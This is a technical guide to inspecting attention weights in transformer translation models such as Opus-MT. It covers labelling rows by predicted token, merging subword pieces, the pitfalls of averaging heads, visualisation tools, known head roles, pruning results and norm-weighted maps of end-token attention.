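Hugging Face's *MarianMT* documentation, which covers the Opus-MT models, lists three sets of weights in the result: `encoder_attentions`, `decoder_attentions` and `cross_attentions`. Each set has one block of numbers per layer. The four dimensions of a block are the sentence, the head, the token the head is updating and the token it draws on. The documentation labels the last two "sequence_length", but in cross-attention the third is the length of the translation and the fourth is the length of the source. The code counts from 0, so layer 4 is the fifth layer. It helps to decide early whether the notes will count from 0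 or 1.

A few checks catch most faults at this stage:

- Every row sums to 1, within rounding.
- In decoder self-attention, the first row has all its weight on the start token, and every cell for a later token is zero. In 2024 the library's developers had to correct a masking fault in Llama and several related models that arose when users requested weights, according to *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True*.
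- The number of rows equals the number of tokens that the model predicted, including the end token.
- In the forced pass, the model still gives a high probability to most of the tokens that it wrote. If it doesn't, the input is probably wrong.

### Which word a row belongs to

Each row should be labelled with the token the model predicts, but the software stores the row at the position of the input token. In a forced pass, the input is the translation shifted one place to the right, with a start token at the front, so labels taken from the input match each row with the token before the one it helped to produce.

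Suppose a model translates "Greedy banks lend money" into German as "Gierige Ufer verleihen Geld". The second word is wrong, because "Ufer" is the bank of a river and the sentence needs "Banken". One cross-attention head has these weights (the numbers are invented):

| Token fed in | Token predicted | Greedy | banks | lend | money | end token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start token | Gierige | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
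| Gierige | Ufer | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Ufer | verleihen | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| verleihen | Geld | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.04 |

The model produced "Ufer" at the step shown in the second row, which has a weight of 0.78 on "banks". This head drew on the right source word, so the search for the cause should move elsewhere, perhaps to the encoder heads that should have connected "banks" with "lend" and "money". If the labels come from the first column, the third row is labeled "Ufer", and its largest weight is 0.79 on "lend". A reader would conclude that the head had wrongly attended to the verb instead of the noun, and would attribute the error to "lend". Every other row would also look misaligned by one word.

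A widely copied example contains this mistake. The instructions for the display tool BertViz, which Ecosyste.ms' *BertViz* reproduces, show how to draw the attention of Opus-MT English-German for "Sie sieht den kleinen Elefanten." ("She sees the small elephant."). The code feeds the German sentence to the decoder without the start token, for which Opus-MT uses its padding token, and labels the rows with the same German tokens. As a result, no row shows the attention used to predict "Sie", and the decoder gets an input that it never receives in normal use. Correcting the example requires putting the start token in front of the German tokens, leaving the end token out of the input, and labeling the rows with the predicted tokens, as the Python code above does.

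In decoder self-attention, only the row labels shift. The columns represent tokens the model has already read, so they keep their input-token labels. The row for "Ufer" has columns for the start token and "Gierige", but not for "Ufer" itself. A cell on the diagonal of the stored grid therefore shows how much a head attended to the most recent token.

The same rule applies to decoder-only models. The attention row that produced the first word of the translation is at the last token of the prompt. Selecting rows by the translation's own positions therefore misses that row and includes an extra one at the end, which belongs to whatever follows the translation.

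If a tool's documentation doesn't say whether it labels attention rows by the predicted token or the input token, a name or number that stays the same in both languages can help determine this. The test uses a sentence with "Obama" in the middle and a cross-attention head that generally follows the word order. If the row labelled "Obama" has its largest weight on "Obama", the tool probably labels rows by prediction. If the largest weight is on the next source word, and the other rows are also off by one, the labels are probably input tokens. The test needs several sentences because a shift can also come from the attention itself. In Koehn and Knowles's German-English model, for example, the attention was one position away from the expected word.

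### Joining word pieces and handling special tokens

Readers think in words, but the maps have a row or column for every word piece. To obtain the weight that a target word $T$ gives to a source word $S$, add up the columns that belong to $S$ and average the rows that belong to $T$:

$$w(T,S)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\sum_{j\in S}\alpha_{ij}$$

where $|T|$ is the number of pieces in the target word. Columns add up because each weight is a share of the same total. Rows need an average, as their sum would exceed 1. The merged rows again sum to 1.

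Adding up the weights of a word's pieces can change which word appears most important. If a head gives 0.18, 0.12, 0.09 and 0.06 to the four pieces of "einkesselte" and 0.30 to a single-token word, the single-token word has the largest individual weight, but "einkesselte" has the larger total, 0.45. Picking the largest weight before adding up the pieces therefore disadvantages words with many pieces, which tend to be rare.

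Averaging the rows is riskier than joining the columns because it dilutes the row where the error occurs. A wrong word of three pieces usually goes wrong at one of them, often the first, and the later pieces only complete it. For diagnosis, it is better to join the columns but keep the row of the first wrong piece.

Another choice is how to handle special tokens. The source usually ends with an end token, and padding tokens bring the shorter sentences in a batch up to a common length. Some multilingual models also read a code for the requested language. Many Opus-MT models with several target languages expect this code before the source text.

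Padding columns should have zero weight, and a program can drop them. In Opus-MT it must not delete every padding token, because the first decoder token is also a padding token. The display should keep the language code's column whenever the error is a wrong output language.

The end token can receive so much weight that the rest of the map looks blank, so people are often tempted to delete it. Suppose a head gives 0.90 to the end token, 0.06 to "banks" and 0.04 to "lend". Removing the end token and rescaling the row to sum to 1 changes the remaining weights to 0.60 and 0.40. The head then appears to divide its attention between the two words, although it gave little weight to either. It is safer to hide the column without rescaling and print the hidden weight beside each row.

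All of these operations lose information, so keep the original weights in the file and apply the changes only to the display.

### What averaging hides

Once the labels are correct, the remaining difficulty is the number of maps. Averaging the maps reduces that number but can also remove the difference between errors and controls.

Averaging attention weights across heads can hide changes in individual heads. Suppose that one of the eight heads in a layer gives a weight of 0.92 to the noun that a pronoun refers to, and the other seven give it 0.04 each. The average is 0.15. In the sentences with errors, the first head's weight drops to 0.12, and the average falls to 0.05. A careful reader might still see this. If the average covers all 48 cross-attention heads of a model and the other 47 stay at 0.04, it falls only from 0.058 to 0.042, which is too small a change to see in the shading. The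 average can also stay the same when two heads change in opposite directions.

Averaging across heads can even show a pattern that no single head produces. If one head always attends to the previous word and another always attends to the next one, their average shows two faint diagonal stripes, though each head produces only one.

Munz and colleagues settled on the second-to-last decoder layer as a compromise when they extended their translation tool, NMTVis, from a recurrent model to a transformer. Both the early layers and the average of all layers connected almost every source word with every target word. The last layer aligned words better but gave too much weight to the final source token.

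The layer Munz and colleagues chose suits a display in which users look for untranslated words. It also fits the earlier finding that the late decoder layers carry most of the information about translation quality. But they judged the layers by how the pictures looked, without measuring an alignment error rate, and used only one model, trained for German to English. For another model, it would be sensible to compare the layers again on a few dozen sentences with known word pairs. They also averaged the attention over the heads in that layer. They left out the separate heads because these would have made the tool more complex and of little use to translators who don't know the architecture. Someone who wants to locate a faulty head needs to see the heads separately.

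Rikters and Pinnis (2018), in *Debugging Translations of Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation Systems*, also adapted a tool from recurrent models to transformers. The tool displays the attention weights and uses them to estimate confidence, so it too must present the weights of many heads in a form a person can understand.

Averaging attention weights across sentences by position is usually meaningless, because position 5 holds different words in different sentences. The average should instead follow a relation, such as the weight from each pronoun to the noun it refers to. Even then, the mean can mislead. If a head gives that relation a weight of 0.9 in half of the sentences and 0.1 in the rest, the mean is 0.5, which is far from the weight in any sentence. A plot with one dot per sentence would show the two groups, and the researcher could then investigate how they differ.

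Instead of averaging the heads, a program can reduce each one to a single number. For example, it can measure the attention weight from the pronoun to its noun in every sentence, then, for each head, subtract the mean weight for the controls from the mean weight for the errors. For Opus-MT English-German, the differences for one type of attention fit into a grid of 6 rows and 8 columns, with one cell per head. The complete maps are then needed only for the few heads with the largest differences.

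### Grids, lines and scales

Most displays draw the weights either as a grid of shaded cells or as lines between two columns of tokens. A grid gives every weight its own cell, so the overall shape of an attention map is easy to see. Lines are easier to follow for a single word, but a full map of 30 by 30 tokens needs 900 lines.

Tools that draw attention weights as lines often leave out the weakest ones. NMTVis, for example, hides every line below a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and a source word receives 0.04 from each of 20 target tokens. The word's total is 0.80, close to the usual 1, but the display shows no line to it, as if it had received no attention. Checking the column total before reporting an omission helps avoid this mistake.

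Plotting software often adjusts the shades in a grid to fit that grid's range of attention weights, so the darkest cell may stand for a weight of 0.9 in one grid and 0.06 in the next. Grids that a reader will compare need the same scale, preferably from 0 to 1.

### Tools and the questions they answer

BertViz suits someone who has a sentence and a suspect head and wants to see which tokens the head connects. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes its three views. The head view draws the attention in one layer as lines, with a colour for each head and a thickness that reflects the weight. Users can select single heads or show the attention for only one token. The model view shows small pictures of all heads in a table, with a row for each layer and a column for each head, and users can click a picture to enlarge it. This view helps users quickly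 notice heads with unusual attention patterns, at least in models of moderate size.

One of Vig's examples resembles a translation problem. GPT-2, an early decoder-only model, continued two texts that began "The doctor asked the nurse a question". The next word was "She" in one text and "He" in the other. In one head, the attention weight from "She" to "nurse" was large, while "He" had more weight on "doctor". Vig took this as a possible source of gender bias in the model. A translator working into a language with gendered nouns could look for the same kind of link.

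The neuron view shows how the entries of the query and key vectors combine into an attention weight. Vig used it on a head whose weights decreased steadily with distance. The query vectors were almost the same for all words except the first, so the weights depended little on the content of the text, and a few entries appeared to account for most of the pattern. In its current form, the view doesn't work with translation models. It needs query and key vectors that the Transformers library doesn't return, and it supports only the modified versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa that come with the tool.

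The other two views support encoder-decoder models and let users switch between encoder, decoder and cross-attention. They become slow with long inputs or large models, so users can limit the display to certain layers and, in the model view, certain heads. RepoPi's *jessevig bertviz* dates the latest code change to 8 January 2026, so BertViz was still being maintained this year.

*SANVis* (Park, Na and colleagues, 2019) groups heads in a layer that behave alike, which BertViz users have to do by eye. It represents each attention map by all its weights and by the total weight on earlier words, on later words and on the word itself. A clustering algorithm then groups similar maps into piles. Users can also sort the heads by the direction of their attention or by entropy, and sorting by entropy puts heads that concentrate on a single word at the top. Another view draws the flow from layer to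 layer as bands of varying width, but it averages the heads and so has the drawbacks described above.

SANVis's most original part, HeadLens, summarizes one head over many sentences. It collects the head's query and key vectors for every word in a set of validation sentences and groups them into clusters. The published example has 16 query clusters and 16 key clusters. HeadLens then scores each pair of query and key clusters, 256 in this example. A high score means that words in the query cluster tend to give large weights to words in the key cluster. Clicking on a pair shows the most frequent words in both clusters and their parts of speech.

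Park and colleagues trained a transformer with the original base settings on English-French lecture transcripts. In one cross-attention head, HeadLens matched French subject pronouns such as "nous" and "vous" with English verbs. The pronoun is the token fed in when the model is about to write the verb, so the head is attending to the English word to be translated next. The paper labels this head inconsistently. Its text places the head in layer 7, although the base settings have only six layers, while the caption calls it head 7 in layer 4. The 2019 web demonstration was built for Park and colleagues' own kind of model, so anyone who wants to apply the method to Opus-MT will probably have to rebuild it.

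*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also summarizes a head over many sentences, but it shows individual words instead of cluster statistics. It places every query and every key from a collection of sentences in one plot. The vectors have 64 entries in the models studied, so a program first reduces them to two or three dimensions. Ideally, a query lies close to the keys to which it gives large weights.

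In the raw data, queries and keys often form two separate clouds, which makes the distances hard to interpret. Yeh and colleagues move the clouds together without changing the attention. If $x$ is a query, $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ are the keys and $v$ is any fixed vector, then

$$\mathrm{softmax}(\langle x,y_1+v\rangle,\langle x,y_2+v\rangle,\ldots)=\mathrm{softmax}(\langle x,y_1\rangle,\langle x,y_2\rangle,\ldots)$$

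The product $\langle x,y\rangle$ determines the score for query $x$ and key $y$. Adding $v$ to every key raises all the scores for $x$ by the same amount, $\langle x,v\rangle$. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the program can shift all the keys to give them the same centre as the queries without changing the attention weights.

This kind of plot can show what a head generally matches, such as whether it pairs words by meaning or by position. It can't show what went wrong in a particular sentence, and its two-dimensional distances only approximate the distances in the original 64 dimensions. Yeh and colleagues built the tool for self-attention in BERT, GPT-2 and the image model ViT. The mathematics would be the same for cross-attention, with queries from the decoder and keys from the encoder, but a user would have to add support for it.

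The interface in *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is more useful when nobody yet knows which head to look at. It opens with a scatter plot of texts, which users can colour or filter by length or by a quality score. Next to it, a grid of layers and heads shows how important each head is for the model's predictions. Each cell in the decoder grid has an upper half for cross-attention and a lower half for self-attention. Selecting a head and then a token displays the corresponding row of weights over the text. The interface can also colour the text by input attribution, which uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to a prediction.

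Li and colleagues tried the interface on an English-to-Chinese Opus-MT model with 6 layers and 8 heads per layer. Only a few heads in the encoder and decoder stood out as important. Some of these concentrated on neighbouring tokens or on the same sentence, and others on tokens with a similar meaning. The cross-attention heads linked either matching words or matching sentences. The grid shortens the search, but its scores reflect how much a head matters to the model's predictions in general. A head can be very important for translation but unrelated to the error under investigation, so comparing errors with controls is a better guide for diagnosis.

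The interface handles both encoder-decoder and decoder-only models. In 2023, Li and colleagues described it as under active development. It loads models through the Transformers library but predates version 5 of that library, so it may need an older version.

NMTVis is meant more for people who want to correct a translated document than for people who want to understand the model. Besides the filters for finding poor translations, it has an attention view and a beam search view. Pointing at a source word in the attention view highlights the target words linked to it by attention, and pointing at a target word highlights the linked source words. The beam search view shows the candidate translations as a tree, with each word coloured by its probability. A user can pick another branch or type a new word, and the model retranslates the rest of the sentence.

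The system can also train the model on the corrections. In the German article where the model never translated "MÜ" as "MT", Munz and colleagues corrected fewer than five of the 29 cases and continued training on the corrected sentences. Afterwards, the model translated all or almost all of the remaining cases correctly. This repair needed no knowledge of any particular head. NMTVis supports a recurrent model and a transformer, and its developers published the code and the trained models with the paper in 2021.

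Small web applications that need no installation can also give a first look. *Visualize Attentions in Translated Text (English to Chinese)* translates a sentence and shows its self-attention, along with the cross-attention for whichever word the user hovers over. It runs its own model, so it is useful for learning to read attention maps but not for examining another system's errors.

| Tool | Models | Release and upkeep |
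|---|---|---|
| BertViz, head and model views | Encoder-only, decoder-only and encoder-decoder | 2019; code changed in January 2026 |
| BertViz, neuron view | Modified BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa | As above |
| SANVis | Encoder-decoder, shown on English-French | Web demonstration, 2019 |
| NMTVis | Recurrent and transformer translation models | Code and trained models, 2021 |
| AttentionViz | BERT, GPT-2 and ViT; self-attention only | Web demonstration, 2023 |
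| Li and colleagues' interface | Encoder-decoder and decoder-only | Code, 2023; then in active development |

The four tools other than BertViz are research prototypes, so it is prudent to check that one still installs before relying on it. For many tasks, a short program that plots the saved weights is enough, and it lets the user control labels, scales and special tokens.

### Matching the display to the task

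| Task | Suitable display | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| See which source words a wrong word drew on | One row per head, as a grid or as lines | Label the row by the predicted token |
| Check a suspected omission | Column totals, or the second-to-last decoder layer averaged over its heads | Hidden weak lines; another layer may suit another model |
| Check whether a pronoun drew on its noun | One dot per sentence for each head, errors beside controls | A mean can hide two groups |
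| Find candidate heads among hundreds | Grid of layers and heads, coloured by the difference between errors and controls | Test the candidates on the reserved sentences |
| Get an overview of a model's heads in one sentence | BertViz's model view, or the piles in SANVis | A single sentence is weak evidence |
| Learn what one head generally connects | HeadLens, or an AttentionViz plot | Not built for every translation model |
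| Inspect translation by a decoder-only model | The rectangle from translation to source, with the share outside it printed beside each row | The first word's row lies at the end of the prompt |
| Correct a document without studying the model | NMTVis's attention and beam search views | Its attention view doesn't separate the heads |

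## What attention heads do when translation goes well

Many attention maps look faulty even when the translation is correct. A head may put most of its weight on the final full stop in sentence after sentence, or attend to the previous word, whatever it is. An inspector who doesn't know these patterns will mistake them for the cause of an error. Most of the evidence about them comes from small encoder-decoder models trained between 2019 and 2023, usually with six encoder and six decoder layers, so the patterns may be more or less common in larger systems.

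### Three roles in the encoder

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, trained models with 8 heads per layer to translate from English into Russian, German and French. To find the encoder heads that matter most, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the score of the predicted token and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the units that contributed to it. In each layer, a few heads received a much larger share of the score than the rest. Voita and colleagues examined the attention maps of these heads and found three roles.

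Positional heads attend to a neighbouring word. Voita and colleagues called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position, such as one word to the left, at least 90% of the time. The map of such a head shows a stripe beside the diagonal, whatever the sentence is about. The stripe is usually dark because the largest weight in each row averaged more than 0.8 for every positional head.

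Syntactic heads connect words that stand in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. Many related words are also neighbours, so a head that only tracks position would often find them by accident. Voita and colleagues therefore compared each head with a baseline that always picks the word at the most common distance for that relation, and they counted a head as syntactic only if it was at least 10% more accurate. They took the correct links from an automatic parser. The table gives the best head's accuracy in percent, with the baseline in brackets, for two English-Russian models. One was trained on data from the WMT translation conference and the other on film subtitles.

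| Link | WMT data | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Verb to subject | 45 (35) | 77 (45) |
| Subject to verb | 52 (35) | 70 (45) |
| Verb to object | 78 (41) | 61 (46) |
| Object to verb | 73 (41) | 84 (46) |
| Noun to adjective | 74 (72) | 81 (80) |
| Adjective to noun | 82 (72) | 81 (80) |
| Verb to adverb | 48 (46) | 38 (33) |
| Adverb to verb | 52 (46) | 42 (33) |

Even the best head for finding objects in the WMT model missed the parser's choice in 22% of cases, so it is not unusual for this head to fail to connect a verb with its object in a single sentence. How well heads track syntax also depends on the training data. Voita and colleagues suspect that the subtitle model tracked subjects more closely because 53% of subjects in the subtitles were in the first or second person, compared with 9% in the WMT data, and Russian verb endings change with person.

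A single head in the first layer played the third role, pointing to the rarest words in the sentence. In the subtitle model, it gave its largest weight to the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that contained a fairly uncommon token. Its map has a dark column under one word, often a name. The column would be there even in a correct translation, although it may seem to explain the error if the model mistranslates that name. This head was the most important in its layer, but its weights were spread fairly widely. Some display tools sort heads by how sharply they concentrate their weight, which would rank this one lower.

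*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann, 2020) mentions two further roles that Correia and colleagues described in 2019: some heads spread their weight over the pieces of a split word, and others point to a question mark at the end of the sentence.

### What pruning showed

Voita and colleagues tested what the remaining heads were for by removing them. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and continued to train the model with a penalty for every nonzero gate. Nearly all the gates ended up at 0 or 1. In the first experiment they pruned only the encoder and kept the decoder's parameters fixed so the decoder could not adapt to compensate for the lost heads.

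The English-Russian WMT model lost only 0.15 BLEU when 38 of its 48 encoder heads were removed, and the subtitle model lost 0.25 BLEU with just 4 heads left. Heads with a recognisable role were the last to be removed, and a subtitle model with 17 encoder heads still had at least one head for every role.

In a second experiment, Voita and colleagues put gates on all 144 heads. The full WMT model scored 29.6 BLEU, and the table shows the change from that score. The last column is for models they trained from scratch with the same arrangement of heads.

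| Heads left in total | Encoder | Decoder self-attention | Cross-attention | Change after pruning | Change when trained anew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 14 | 31 | 30 | +0.02 | −0.13 |
| 58 | 12 | 21 | 25 | −0.24 | −0.65 |
| 36 | 8 | 13 | 15 | −0.54 | −1.04 |
| 26 | 5 | 9 | 12 | −0.70 | −1.19 |

Pruning removed the encoder heads first, and in the most heavily pruned models, cross-attention had lost the fewest heads. Within the decoder, self-attention heads survived mainly in the lower layers and cross-attention heads in the higher ones. Voita and colleagues infer that the lower layers mostly continue the target text, while the higher layers use information from the source. Someone with limited time to look for errors could reasonably start with cross-attention in the higher decoder layers.

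The heads that pruning removed may still matter in a diagnosis. The model kept training while the gates closed, so the surviving heads had time to take over lost functions. Voita and colleagues saw positional heads begin to track grammatical links as well. Pruning therefore shows which heads a model can learn to do without, though those heads may have been doing something in the original model. BLEU would also barely change if the model lost a head that decides the gender of a few pronouns. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025), a theoretical study of why transformers have both specialised and dispensable heads, cites later evidence that a head's effect can depend on context.

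### Fixed patterns in place of learned ones

Because so many encoder heads only follow positions, Raganato and colleagues tested whether they need to learn anything. Before training, they replaced seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer with fixed patterns. Three patterns put all their weight on the current, previous or next token. Two covered the wider context, one to the left and one to the right, and the last two put more weight towards the start and the end of the sentence, respectively. In the wider patterns, the weight grows with the cube of the position. For the fifth word of a sentence, the left-context pattern gives the first three words weights of 0.03, 0.22 and 0.75.

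These patterns take no account of what the words mean, yet translation hardly suffered:

| Encoder heads per layer | English-German | German-English | English-Vietnamese | Vietnamese-English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 learned | 25.02 | 30.99 | 29.85 | 26.15 |
| 7 fixed, 1 learned | 24.63 | 30.61 | 31.05 | 29.16 |
| 8 fixed | 24.64 | 30.56 | 31.45 | 28.97 |

The figures are BLEU scores. The fixed patterns even helped with Vietnamese, which had only 133,000 sentence pairs, presumably because the model did not have to learn them from so little data. A single learned head with no fixed heads did worse than either mixture in all four directions.

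Raganato and colleagues then disabled one pattern at a time in the trained models. The English-German model lost 3.05 BLEU without the previous-word pattern, 2.08 without the next-word pattern and 1.42 without the left context. Disabling either of the patterns that give more weight to words near the start or end of the sentence changed the score by at most 0.3. So stripes beside the diagonal can be essential to good translation, even if an inspector can learn little from them about the meaning of a sentence.

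The learned head mattered more for ambiguous words. On ContraWSD, a contrastive test set for German words with several meanings, the German-English model with one learned head chose the correct translation in 83.4% of cases, and in 81.6% with that head disabled. In the version with a one-layer decoder instead of six layers, disabling the head lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 76.1%. Disabling it in the six-layer version did not hurt subject-verb agreement, even over long distances. The comparison doesn't completely isolate word meaning, since disabling the head also lowered general quality, and Raganato and colleagues did not run the ambiguity tests on a model trained with eight fixed heads. Still, someone tracing a wrong word sense has more reason to examine encoder heads whose weights vary with the words than heads that apply the same positional pattern to every sentence.

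### Cross-attention before and after the word

It is normal for some cross-attention heads to look one word behind. In *A Closer Look at Transformer Attention for Multilingual Translation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained one model to translate between English and each of German, French and Romanian. They then adapted it to each of the six directions separately and compared its attention with human word alignments, counting only content words.

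Some heads in the early decoder layers gave their largest weight to the source word that corresponds to the latest word in the translation so far. Zhang and colleagues assigned heads to this role only if their accuracy was above 80%. Heads in the later layers more often pointed to the source word that the model was about to translate, and the threshold for these was 70%. Suppose a model has written "Gierige Banken" for "Greedy banks lend money" and is about to write "verleihen". An early head may put most of its weight on "banks" and a late one on "lend", and both are working correctly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the early heads collect the full context of the latest word, including the source words that follow it, before later heads select what comes next.

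Because of this difference, labelling a map's rows by the predicted token makes early heads look one word late. The test that uses a name such as "Obama" to show how a tool labels its rows therefore needs a head from a late layer.

The best single head for the next word was in the fifth of the six layers and reached an accuracy of 0.83. Munz and colleagues also chose the second-to-last layer for their display. For 94.3% to 97.2% of content words, at least one of the eight heads in that layer pointed to the right source word. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the model to single directions, this figure rose slightly in five of the six directions, while the accuracy of the best single head fell in four and stayed the same in two.

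They attribute this to cooperation between heads. A source sentence can have several correct translations with different word orders, and heads may differ in which one they follow. "Yesterday she bought a lamp" can begin in French with "Hier" or "Elle", so before the model produces the first word, one head may point to "Yesterday" and another to "she". The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the changes are mostly a fraction of a percentage point and eight attempts make at least one hit likely anyway. If their mistakes were independent, five heads with the accuracies reported for German-English in that layer would include a correct one 99.9% of the time. Whether or not the explanation is right, disagreement between late heads about the next source word is not evidence of an error.

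Zhang and colleagues also repeated the pruning experiment. Removing about two thirds of the 144 heads lowered the average score from 28.82 to 28.54 BLEU. Between 49 and 64 heads remained in each of the six translation directions, and 45 of them were the same in all six. However, a shared head did not always have the same role in each direction. One encoder head connected verbs with their objects at an accuracy of 0.65 in English-German but only 0.06 in German-English. The controls should therefore come from the same translation direction as the errors.

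A model with a less accurate head can still translate better. The best encoder head for verb-object links had an accuracy of 0.58 in a model trained only on German-English and 0.46 in the adapted multilingual model, which translated slightly better.

### Heavy attention to the end token

The most common false alarm in cross-attention is a map in which one output word after another attends mainly to the end token or the final full stop, as if the model had stopped using the source. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà investigated why this happens in a German-English model with 6 layers and 4 heads per attention module. They trained it on 1.9 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament and tested it on 508 hand-aligned pairs.

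They derived alignments in the usual way, from the average of the four heads in each layer, and then classified the wrong links. When they read the alignment at the predicted token, 60.6% of the errors in the best layer were links to the end token or the final full stop. When they read it at the latest token in the target prefix, the share in the best layer was 38.7%. The affected words included function words and content words, words without a direct German counterpart, and the later pieces of split words.

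Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the explanation in the value vectors. The end token's value vector has a length, or norm, close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to the output however much weight it receives. The layer then adds this small output to the vector that already carries information from the target prefix, so the prefix remains dominant. The model used the end token this way in four of five training runs with different random starting values, and used the full stop in the fifth.

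Because each row of attention weights must sum to 1, a head must distribute its weight even when no token is relevant. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds the same constraint in a simplified mathematical model, where heads that do not focus on the relevant token have to focus on irrelevant ones. A head can put this weight on a token with a tiny value vector, which adds little to the head's output.

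An invented example shows the arithmetic. A model is translating "Guten Morgen", has written "Good" and is about to write "morning". One cross-attention head has these weights:

| Source token | Attention weight | Norm of value vector | Weight × norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guten | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| Morgen | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.200 |
| end token | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 |

In the raw map, the head attends mostly to the end token, but "Morgen" contributes almost six times as much to the output. The output is also small, with a norm of at most 0.315. If the end token's weight of 0.7 had also gone to "Morgen", that word alone would have contributed 0.9. The large weight on the end token therefore does show that this head took little from the source at this step.

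Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude from such cases that the attention weights align words badly but largely explain the model's predictions. To check whether predictions relied on the target prefix when attention went to the end token, they added slight random noise to the vectors of the source words and measured how much the probability of the next word varied, then did the same with the prefix. In their main example, the prefix strongly influenced "gentlemen", which followed "ladies and". A separate measure based on gradients showed that "thanking" strongly influenced "for", and "begin" strongly influenced "by". All three predicted words could be guessed from the English alone, and the model attended heavily to the end token or full stop when predicting them. The first piece of the surname "Burtone", which could not be guessed this way, depended almost entirely on the source.

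Counts over the whole test set fit this account fairly well. The table shows, for each word class, how often more than half of a word's attention went to the end token or full stop.

| Word class | Share |
|---|---|
| Adpositions (such as "of" and "by") | 49.1% |
| Particles | 33.9% |
| Subordinating conjunctions | 30.7% |
| Nouns | 24.0% |
| Pronouns | 14.0% |
| Verbs | 12.4% |
| Determiners | 9.4% |
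| Numbers | 6.8% |
| Auxiliary verbs | 4.5% |

Prepositions can often be predicted from the preceding verb, whereas a number has to come from the source. But predictability from the prefix is probably only part of the explanation, because auxiliary verbs and determiners are among the least affected even though they are function words, and nearly a quarter of nouns are affected.

Because the vectors are near zero, it follows from the formula that a head passes on little source information when it attends to the end token. The claim about predictions is less certain. The paper gives word-by-word source and prefix contributions for one sentence, and the counts by word class only correlate with these contributions. Ferrando and Costa-jussà did not force a head away from the end token to see whether the next word changed. Source information can also reach the prediction through other heads or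 earlier layers. All five runs used the same architecture and language pair.

Heavy attention to the end token is weak evidence of an error until the inspector has compared it with correct translations of words from the same class. A weight of 0.8 on the end token is ordinary for a preposition but rarer for a number, where it is worth checking. Sometimes the dependence on the prefix is itself the problem, as in the extreme case of hallucination, but the weight alone does not show whether that dependence is harmful.

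### Norm-weighted maps

A map can take the value vectors into account. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed multiplying each attention weight by the norm of the vector that the head actually adds to the output. If $x_j$ is the incoming vector of token $j$, this transformed vector is

$$f(x_j)=(x_jW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

where $W^V$ and $b^V$ produce the value vector and $W^O$ is the part of the layer's output matrix that belongs to the head. The output for token $i$ is the sum of $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$ over all tokens $j$, so each cell of the new map contains $\|\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\|$. Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured the value vector before it passes through $W^O$. Kobayashi and colleagues include that step, because the matrix can lengthen or shorten the vector.

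Kobayashi and colleagues first tried the method on BERT, an encoder-only language model. Its separator token and punctuation marks received large weights but contributed little, because their transformed vectors tended to be shortest where their weights were largest. This agrees with an earlier experiment they cite, in which Clark and colleagues found that changing the weights on the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions. Frequent words in general had shorter vectors, although their attention weights were no smaller than those of rare words. A map of raw attention weights can therefore exaggerate the role of "the" or "of" as well as the end token.

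In translation, the norms made alignments more accurate. Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-English models on the same parliamentary data and tested them with both ways of reading the map. Ferrando and Costa-jussà later built on that implementation and tried two remedies of their own. One masks the end token and the final full stop, so the link goes to the source word with the next-largest weight. The other weights heads by their estimated effect. The table gives alignment error rates in percent for the best layer, averaged over five training runs.

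| Method | At the predicted token | At the latest token in the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Heads weighted by importance | 47.6 | 27.1 |
| Norm-weighted | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| End token and full stop masked | 39.3 | 23.5 |
| Masked, and heads weighted by importance | 38.5 | 22.1 |

At the predicted token, masking accounts for nearly all of the drop in error rate from 47.7% to 38.5%. Weighting the heads adds at most 0.8 points, which is less than the variation between training runs. The masked result also shows that when the end token takes most of a head's attention, the largest remaining weight is often on the right source word. Two conventional alignment programs, fast-align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%, so even the best attention map at the predicted token is a poor substitute for them.

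The second column has lower error rates, but it shows which source word matches the word the model has just written, whereas an inspector usually wants to know what the model drew on for the next word. The second layer was best for the latest token and the fifth for the predicted token, in line with what Zhang and colleagues found for single heads.

Choosing the layer with the largest average norm is unreliable. In the second column, this rule matched the best layer, with an error rate of 25.0%, but at the predicted token its error rate was 83.0%. Kobayashi and colleagues left the reason open, but the rule probably selected an early layer whose heads were still attending to the previous word.

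Norm-weighted maps also have limits, because a norm measures a vector's length and ignores its direction. Two large contributions can cancel each other out, and a long vector can point in a direction that later layers don't use. Kobayashi and colleagues combine several heads by adding up each head's vector for a given source token before taking the norm, which at least accounts for cancellation between heads.

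The calculation needs only a few more lines than the raw map. This code continues the earlier example with Opus-MT and uses the same layer and head:

```python
layer, head, size = 4, 2, 64                 # fifth layer, third head
attention = model.model.decoder.layers[layer].encoder_attn
part = slice(head * size, (head + 1) * size)

with torch.no_grad():
    values = attention.v_proj(result.encoder_last_hidden_state)[0, :, part]
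    transformed = values @ attention.out_proj.weight[:, part].T

norm_map = one_map * transformed.norm(dim=-1)
```

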